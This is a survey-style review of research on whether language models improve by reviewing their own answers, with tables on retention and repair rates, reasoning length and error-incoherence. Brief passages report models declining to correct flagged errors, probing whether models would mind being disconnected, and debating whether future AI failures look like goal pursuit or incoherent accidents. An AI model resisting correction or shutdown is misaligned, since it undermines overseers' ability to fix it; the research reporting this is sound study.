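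*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut reasoning traces at several points and sampled eight answers from each point. The answers varied less when the cut came later, and by the end they varied little, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Each set of answers continued the same trace, so their agreement doesn't show that separate runs would agree.

Late reviews also seem weaker. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection became rarer, less complete and shallower after a model's first solution. When the researchers inserted a message pointing out an error in a later solution, the model changed the wording but kept the faulty reasoning in 64.2% of responses, and refused to correct the error in 31.1%.

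A model's earlier reasoning may keep it from changing its answer. Guo and colleagues tested this with two models. At points where a model had a wrong candidate answer, they had it continue either with or without its previous reasoning. In both conditions, the model had the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and conflicts.

| Model | Kept the wrong answer, reasoning present → removed (%) | Reached the right answer, reasoning present → removed (%) |
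|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 56.7 → 25.0 | 10.0 → 18.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 47.7 → 9.1 | 11.4 → 15.9 |

When their earlier reasoning was removed, the models gave up wrong answers much more often but rarely found the right one. They also made more errors when the candidate answer had been right. So if a review makes a model more likely to drop its first answer, separate runs may differ more, unless the model can also tell which answer is better.

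## Whether a model can find and repair its own errors without new information

Dropping a wrong answer helps only if the model can recognize the error and find a better answer. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question, its own answer and a request to look again.

### The 2023 result

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) strongly challenged early reports of successful self-review. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. Some earlier studies, including Reflexion, had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains from this method, then tested the models without the answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

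| Model and test | First answer | Review with answer key | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the request for review pushed GPT-3.5 towards them. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

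Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains came from information in the review prompt. In one of the Self-Refine tests, the model had to write text that met a list of requirements, and the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With those prompts, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

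These totals do not show how well a model repairs errors. Reitich (2026) demonstrates this in *Correction and Corruption* with GPT-4's result on GSM8K. The model's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200, so it spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine of its original answers were wrong, so it could have repaired none and spoiled eight, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17.

### Where repeated review leads

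Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use the retention and repair rates to predict accuracy over many rounds. After a review, the correct answers are the old correct ones that survived plus the old wrong ones that the review repaired. With k for the retention rate, r for the repair rate and aₜ for the chance of a correct answer after t rounds:

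aₜ = k × aₜ₋₁ + r × (1 − aₜ₋₁)

The chance stops moving when a round leaves it unchanged. Setting both aₜ and aₜ₋₁ to the same value L and solving gives the limit that Liu and colleagues also use:

L = r / (1 − k + r)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the chance gets there. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by k − r:

aₜ = L + (k − r)ᵗ × (a₀ − L)

Suppose a model reviews its answer to a yes/no question with a retention rate of 0.95 (the chance of keeping a right answer) and a repair rate of 0.20 (the chance of correcting a wrong one). If the model starts with a 0.60 chance of being right, one review raises it to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.65. With repeated reviews, the chance approaches 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.80, and each review closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

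Yang and colleagues predict only accuracy. The agreement rates below are an addition to their theory, and assume that separate runs are independent.

| Rounds of review | Start at 0.60: chance correct | Agreement rate | Start at 0.90: chance correct | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
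| Limit | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The same review makes answers more consistent from one starting point and less consistent from the other. Accuracy and agreement can also move in opposite directions. A model that starts with a 0.10 chance of being right has an agreement rate of 0.82, because it nearly always gives the same wrong answer. Three reviews raise its accuracy to about 0.50 and lower its agreement rate to 0.50, the lowest possible rate when there are two possible answers. Further reviews raise both, but agreement never rises above 0.68 again.

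Since the starting point stops mattering after enough rounds of review, the result depends on the repair and retention rates. For a given prompt and question, the model learns those rates in training, so although review changes the answer, training largely determines where it ends up. With a repair rate of 0.20, the model would need a retention rate of about 0.995 to reach an agreement rate of 0.95 on this question.

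Yang and colleagues tested their predictions of accuracy on various combinations of eight models and eight tests. They estimated the two rates from one round, and the predicted curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds. With Llama 3 8B, they also supplied the first answers to set the starting accuracy at six levels from 0% to 100%, and accuracy ended at about the same value each time. They conclude that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. That conclusion applies to a particular model and prompt, and training can change the rates.

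Their review prompt only repeated the question, so the tests show little about detailed critiques. The theory also assumes that the rates stay the same from round to round. This assumption fails if some errors are much easier to repair than others, because the easy ones are repaired first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A DeepSeek model repaired 20% of its errors in the first round and then stalled, whereas a steady 20% per round would have repaired about 49% after three. GPT-3.5 and Claude had repaired 68% and 61% of their errors by the third round. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

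Rates averaged over a whole test can also be misleading. The variable model described earlier is right 70% of the time on every question, while the fixed model always gets the same 70% of questions right. If each answers every question a second time without seeing its first answers, the variable model will appear to have retention and repair rates of 70%. The fixed model will appear to have a retention rate of 100% and a repair rate of 0%, though neither model has reviewed its answers. A high retention rate may therefore mean only that a model tends to answer a question the same way each time.

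### What the rates look like in practice

In an earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for 11 models. The table gives percentages for five of them on GSM8K. The last column shows the limit, calculated by applying the formula to the measured rates.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after one review | Retention rate | Repair rate | Implied limit |
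|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2 → 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 → 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 → 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7 → 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 99 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have almost the same limit. Review raised GPT-3.5's accuracy because it started below the limit, and lowered GPT-4's because it started above. This makes the 2023 result less surprising, since strong models have few errors to repair and many correct answers that review could make wrong. Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, review that changes more than 1 in 19 correct answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

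Prompts that raise one rate mostly lower the other. When Yang and colleagues simply asked Llama 3 8B again, its retention rate averaged 90.9% over three tests and its repair rate 29.3%. With a prompt that encouraged confidence, the rates were 96.2% and 14.6%, and with one that encouraged criticism, they were 67.8% and 48.7%. Training worked better than prompting. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions that came with a right or wrong first answer, with the correct final answer as the target. This raised both rates above those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task, which is good evidence that models can be trained to keep right answers and repair wrong ones.

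More recent models still give mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models on GSM8K, on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and on judging whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. But Qwen3-Coder 30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause rose from 56.1% to 83.7%.

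Some of the gains may come from faults in the set-up of the first attempt. In Zhang's study, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on its first attempt in the 2024 study. Zhang's checks show that token limits and how software extracts answers can change the measured effect of review.

Zhang also trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the classifier chose. The first answer therefore seems to contain usable signs of error that the model does not act on by itself. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show whether the classifiers were trained and tested on separate questions. On Corr2Cause, using the classifier for Qwen3-Coder eliminated the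 whole 27.6-point gain from revision.

### People and models revising the same answers

People might do better than models under the same conditions. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same three tasks. The first was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews. The second was to pick which of four explanations led to a given answer, for 709 mathematics questions. The third was to answer 250 questions about the order of events. Each participant answered, then saw the question again with an earlier answer and could keep or change that answer. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, usually four or five per item.

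The table shows the relative change after revision, with positive figures for improvement. Lower error is better for the film ratings.

| Reviser | Error in film ratings, before → after | Film ratings (%) | Mathematics (%) | Order of events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | +17.8 | +6.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | −5.1 | −1.0 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | −11.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
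| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | −29.2 | −1.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | −14.8 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | −8.4 | +0.6 | −3.0 |

People had more room to improve than the models on the film ratings, and after revision their error was similar to the models'. On mathematics, people and Claude both started at about 83%, so room to improve does not explain why people rose to 88.0% while Claude fell to 81.5%.

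The study also measured how far people agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose from 0.82 to 0.89 for film ratings, from 0.69 to 0.73 for mathematics and from 0.53 to 0.56 for the order of events. But the second figure in each pair includes cases in which people revised someone else's answer, and seeing that answer could increase agreement even without self-review.

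Tao and colleagues tested whether models gain anything from seeing their first answer by having each model either revise it or answer again without it, ten times each. In mathematics, four of the five models did about equally well both ways, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. On film ratings, all five did worse when revising. On event ordering, Claude scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering afresh. Tao and colleagues write that revision never gave a significant gain, but they mark this one as significant in their table.

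The prompt probably accounts for part of the harm. It attributed the earlier answer to another annotator, even when the answer was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. A more neutral prompt, which asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, led to far fewer revisions of film ratings and reduced the harm, but did not eliminate it.

People and models also revised one another's answers. In nearly every combination, people improved the answers they revised, or made them no worse overall, whether those answers came from other people or from models. Models mostly made one another's film ratings worse but improved people's, which had larger errors to begin with. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved answers from a broad range of sources. Tao and colleagues conclude that models revise an answer towards the one they would have given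 themselves, which helps when their own answer is better than the original.

The models detected some of their errors in mathematics, where they were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. For film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. In a further mathematics test, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Dropping a wrong answer and choosing at random among the other three would repair 33.3% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. Much of the benefit came from the models keeping their right answers, which they did 97% to 99.9% of the time. Finding an error is therefore a separate problem from repairing it, which the weaker models had trouble doing even when they were told an answer was wrong.

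The study's appendix adds two newer models, each run five times on the mathematics task. After revision, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Scores also varied more between runs, with the standard deviation rising from 0.27 to 0.50 points for GPT-5-mini and from 0.35 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2. If errors on different questions are independent, the figures for GPT-5.2 imply that the chance of two runs agreeing on whether a question is answered correctly fell from about 98% to 92%. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but there is little other direct evidence on consistency, and these results suggest that review reduces it.

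### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures: without outside information, a model that revises its own answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the correct one. Let X stand for the question together with everything stored in the model's weights, Y for the correct answer and A for the model's first answer. The model produced A from X and some random draws that have nothing to do with Y. Anyone who fully knows X therefore learns nothing more about Y from A:

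H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and the line separates what is uncertain from what is known. The result is closely related to the data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about its source.

The equation is correct, but it describes an observer who instantly works out everything that X implies. Suppose a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The question determines the answer, so this observer has no uncertainty about it from the start. A real model may still guess 83 and 104. Multiplying them gives 8,632, which shows that the guess is wrong, and further work can lead to 89 and 97. The check required no outside information because the question already implied its result.

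The people in the study also revised their own answers without outside information. If the equation ruled out improvement for models, it would also rule it out for people, but the people improved. This suggests that the limit comes from how these models revised, although the reported averages may include some revisions of other people's answers.

Nor do the experiments measure the entropy in the equation. Tao and colleagues estimate information gain from the change in the probability that a model gives the correct answer. For one question, the gain in bits is:

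log₂(new probability / old probability)

A rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 is a gain of about 0.12 bits. The paper acknowledges that this measure restates accuracy and adds no independent evidence. A gain near zero shows that a model did not improve, but not whether it could have.

More information does not always help a real model, because the model may use it badly. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by Mistral to 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, although an ideal observer could have ignored the bad solutions. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

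*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for observers with limited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. Standard information theory implies that AlphaZero gained almost no information, because a short description of the rules and the training method determines the outcome. For an observer with limited computing power, the training produced a great deal of usable structure. The theory shows that computation can create useful information in this sense, but not that a given model's review of its own work will do so.

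### When checking is easier than answering

A model can benefit from reviewing its own answers if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model cannot create information it lacks, but argue that it may hold knowledge that is hard to access. They call extracting this knowledge "sharpening", which means shifting the model towards the answers it rates most highly.

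In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the probability it gives to the whole text. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", the most likely of several continuations has probability 0.4. After "B", one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The most likely text starts with "B" and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model can easily calculate the probability of a given text, but finding the most likely of all possible texts can be extremely hard.

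Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the one the model rated likeliest. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. They then trained some of the models on the chosen answers, and those models improved without the extra sampling. Favoring the answers a model rates likeliest should also make its runs agree more, though possibly on a wrong answer. Their theory of this training requires the original model to give good answers enough probability.

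Liu and colleagues provide a possible exception to that requirement. Their small model solved competition problems through repeated review, including one it had failed in all 128 direct attempts. However, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, so the model may have had a small chance of solving that problem directly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can improve its accuracy by checking its own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge them, and compared the accuracy of the answers it preferred with that of all its answers. The difference is the generation-verification gap. If a model accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy on a question from 50% to 75%, but there is no gain if it accepts both equally often.

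On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the three smaller ones gained almost nothing. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but a model must be able to do the check. The sudoku result fits the large gains that Stav and colleagues found on satisfiability problems.

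Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had approved. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. Average accuracy rose, but the models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions because they could not recognize rare correct ones.

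The reply to the information argument is harder to apply to facts, because reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. But a model may be able to recognize a fact that it cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize the correct answer before they could produce it. When further training on other facts made them forget, recognition lasted longer than recall. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

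This may be consistent with the tiny gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues gave models correct and incorrect answers to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, including errors the models already found plausible. The gap also closes once a model has seen a fact often enough to recall it.

When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model in that state could approve either answer when reviewing its own work, so the review would not help it choose between them.

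## Whether longer reasoning makes results more or less variable

Every review adds text to a reasoning trace, so research on reasoning length gives indirect evidence about review. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variation between runs. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect if rereading made answers more consistent. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It drew a lot of criticism, partly because a share of error is easy to misread.

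### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians usually split error into bias and variance to study what happens when someone trains a model repeatedly on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and run it many times on the same question. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far single runs scatter around that average:

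average error = bias² + variance

One way to calculate bias and variance for a multiple-choice question is to write each answer as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error of a run, known as its Brier score, is the squared distance between its list and the correct one. Suppose the imagined refund agent should approve a refund and does so with probability 0.6. An approval has an error of 0 and a denial has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. The agent's average answer is (0.6, 0.4) and the correct one is (1, 0), so the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, which equals one minus the agent's agreement rate of 0.52. This relationship holds for any number of options, as long as each run picks one.

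Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions / error summed over all questions

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes in every run, and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter. For the refund agent it is 0.48 / 0.80, or 60%.

Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while answers become more consistent. Suppose a model has an average error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, giving an error-incoherence of 25%. A better model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%. Variance has fallen by 40%, but squared bias has fallen much further, from 0.30 to 0.04. If these are Brier scores for single answers, accuracy has risen from 80% to 95% and the agreement rate from 0.90 to 0.94.

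The paper's main measure for multiple-choice tests uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. Hägele and colleagues report that both versions lead to the same broad conclusions.

### Longer questions, longer runs and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. The researchers also asked the models about safety matters, such as whether they would mind being disconnected.

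The models answered each question at least 30 times, which was enough for stable averages over a whole test but not always for a single question. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs were three runs with each of ten sets of sample questions in the prompt. The variance on those tests therefore includes some inconsistency between prompts as well as between repeated runs.

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length, error-incoherence rose with length on every kind of task. On GPQA, variance itself also rose, and faster than bias. But accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, which suggests that the questions with long reasoning were simply harder. Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were right more often.

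They also held difficulty fixed by comparing runs on the same question, split at that question's median length. They measured length in reasoning tokens for GPQA and in actions for SWE-bench. On both benchmarks, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but similar accuracy. Since similar accuracy means roughly the same total error, the longer runs must have varied more.

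The variable and fixed models described earlier showed that runs can vary more without being less accurate. Here the longer runs behave more like the variable model and the shorter runs more like the fixed model.

Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer or tells it to, had a different effect. The budget was low, medium or high for the OpenAI models, and between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, a larger budget raised accuracy, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If total error and variance's share of it both fell, so did variance, so those models probably became more consistent in absolute terms. The drop in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between short and long runs at the same budget.

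These findings are compatible, because longer reasoning can accompany more variable results without causing them. Only the budget experiment changed how long a model could reason. The other two comparisons used reasoning lengths that weren't controlled, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of extra reasoning.

### Ensembling and error correction

A reliable way to reduce variance is ensembling, or averaging several runs. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, with a probability for each option, and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. They then compared ten such groups with no runs in common. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs in a group, and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. With V for the variance of a single run, B² for squared bias and E for the number of runs in each group:

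error-incoherence = (V / E) / (B² + V / E)

The better model in the earlier example has a variance of 0.06 and a squared bias of 0.04. Averaging four runs would lower its error-incoherence from 60% to 27%, and averaging 32 would lower it to about 4%. Unlike majority voting, averaging doesn't change the expected answer, so a model biased towards a wrong option stays just as biased, although its results vary less.

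Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably lower error-incoherence in a similar way, by improving backtracking and error correction. They argue that variance tends to build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it. In a toy experiment, they trained small neural networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface, and error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. If long reasoning goes wrong in the same way, a model that catches its mistakes as it reasons should give more consistent answers, as supporters of explicit review would expect.

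Hägele and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. The companies have not published how their budget settings work. A larger budget also gives a model more room for ordinary forward reasoning and for finishing the problem, so the improvement need not come from review.

They did attempt a check on Qwen3, whose reasoning can be read, by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the trace. On GPQA, this frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, questions with more frequent use of "Wait" had higher error-incoherence, which they suggest might reflect overcautious review. The check doesn't support the conjecture, but it is only weak evidence against it, because a model may write "Wait" more often on questions where it is already unsure, and the word sometimes introduces a new idea instead of a check.

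*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found that removing failed branches from a trace improved accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Hägele and colleagues themselves infer from this that models' natural error correction is currently very ineffective.

### Objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Many critics thought that error-incoherence, a relative measure, could not support this. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be almost 100%, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. A broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would have an error-incoherence of zero.

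Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, agreed about the broken program but replied that the paper is about what the remaining failures look like, not how many there are. He argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. If a very capable model's few failures are mostly variance, the model is less likely to pursue the same wrong goal each time. The team also revised its summary of the research to clarify that error-incoherence is separate from the total amount of error and from how consistent successful runs are.

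That reply defends the measure as a description of failures. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) uses invented examples, scored with the original paper's code, to show that the measure is still not a good guide to consistency. The table shows how many of the nine runs gave each option and the agreement rate those counts imply.

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Agreement rate | Error-incoherence |
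|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine counts as completely incoherent, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets a very low score. Their agreement rates are identical. With single-letter answers, the logarithmic measure over a whole test comes to roughly:

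error-incoherence ≈ runs that depart from the model's most common answer / runs that miss the correct answer

When the most common answer is correct, the two counts are the same and the ratio is 1. Questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to the denominator but not the numerator. As models improve and make fewer such errors, the ratio can climb even if they change their answers less often. The logarithmic version and the Brier version share this flaw. Brier scores would give about 0.89 and 0.11 for the first two rows.

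This matters most for the paper's claim that larger models become less incoherent on easy questions and often more incoherent on the hardest ones. Graham and colleagues re-examined answers to the hardest fifth of MMLU from three families of models. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. But in all three families, the largest model was more consistent in the ordinary sense, with lower scores on four other measures, including how often two runs disagree.

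Graham and colleagues did not retest the results on reasoning length, but the same flaw probably doesn't explain them. Questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. In the comparison of short and long runs on the same questions, accuracy hardly differed.

Other critics focused on difficulty. Models make more slips of every kind on harder tasks, and one critic thought it obvious that variance would then account for more of the error. It isn't quite obvious, because a model can also give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time. Sohl-Dickstein's own summary includes difficulty in the finding, with the forecast that more capable models will make more incoherent errors because they will take on more complex tasks. That forecast doesn't depend on whether length or difficulty is responsible, but predicting whether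 a model would become less consistent by reasoning longer about the same question does.

The comparison within questions answers most of this objection, but another critic raised a further one. A short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. Long runs would then vary more because of how the question is built, whatever the model does, and the experiment can't rule this out.

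Error-incoherence may also cover quite different failures. One critic distinguished agents that lose track of earlier instructions, agents that never look for information they could easily have found, and agents whose values are faulty in some area. To identify the first kind, the critic proposed repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides. If that fixes the behavior, the agent had lost track of the information. The critic expects losing track to be the dominant failure in long runs, since the other two should depend little on length, but has no data. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues acknowledge that describing complex incoherent behavior in more natural settings remains an open problem.

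Some variation isn't a failure. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference. They cite work in which models had to choose between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems, with clear wording and either high stakes or an obvious good answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to group the replies into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of only about 1.06 positions per question. Half ran with their reasoning mode off, and the rest had no such mode or ran at low effort, so this consistency did not depend on long reasoning. But the questions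 were easy to answer consistently, and the method counted only clear contradictions.

### Whether length is a cause or a sign of struggle

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls, and that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. One explanation is that the extra reasoning lowers accuracy. Another is that runs that start badly go on longer, so the length is a symptom of the bad start.

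Several studies show the pattern but don't establish which explanation is right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and found that errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three tests. It attributes a collapse in reasoning to "slow thinking", but the same pattern would appear if models wrote more when they were failing to solve a problem. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily as its responses got longer. But it groups responses by length across problems, so harder problems may account for much of the fall.

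*Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer ones were less accurate even on the same problem. The researchers read responses of different lengths and found that the long ones typically contained an early critical mistake, such as a wrong approach, and that the model rarely recovered from it. This favors the idea that length is a symptom of mistakes, since the mistake came before most of the extra text.

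The link between length and accuracy also holds only for certain questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct run, or slightly shorter. Consistency has a lot of room to change on those questions, because some runs already succeed while others fail.

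*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the best evidence that length in itself has little effect on accuracy. Wang and Reid sampled many solutions from 25 models and paired each short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan for the same question. For one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all solutions, but about zero when the plan was the same. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solution in a pair was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500. For models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the longer solution was 1.9 points more accurate.

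Wang and Reid then looked at what the additional text contained. Checking was more common in pairs where the longer solution won than in pairs where it lost, both for the models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and for the independently trained ones. Restating or elaborating a step was no more common. In a separate experiment, they padded short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding helped little or not at all, and real reasoning of similar length led to accuracy 2 to 25 points higher.

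These results suggest that review can help even when length does not. But pairing solutions by plan probably leaves out the most consequential reviews, in which a model switches to a different plan. Wang and Reid found no effect of length on accuracy, but this leaves open whether the longer solutions agreed with one another more or less often.

Cutting off a trace tests more directly what its later parts do, because everything before the cut stays the same. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They collected 16 traces per question from each model, stopped each trace at many points, and sampled 16 answers from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and final accuracy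 was 9.03 points below that maximum.

The true drop is probably smaller, because each accuracy estimate rests on only 16 answers and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. More reasoning after the peak also did not go with a larger loss. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the peak and accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while on GPQA, 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, which fits the earlier finding that reflection mostly confirms an answer. Among those that changed it, losses became more common relative to gains.

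Runs differed a lot in where the useful reasoning ended. For the same model and question, the share of reasoning after the peak differed by an average of about 20 percentage points between two runs. Guan and colleagues calculated that choosing the best length limit for each question would raise average accuracy from 72% to about 76%, while choosing the best stopping point for each run would raise it to about 81%. No real method could make these choices perfectly, since they depend on knowing which answers are right. Still, the larger gain from choosing for each run suggests that the same amount of reasoning can be too much for one run and too little for another.

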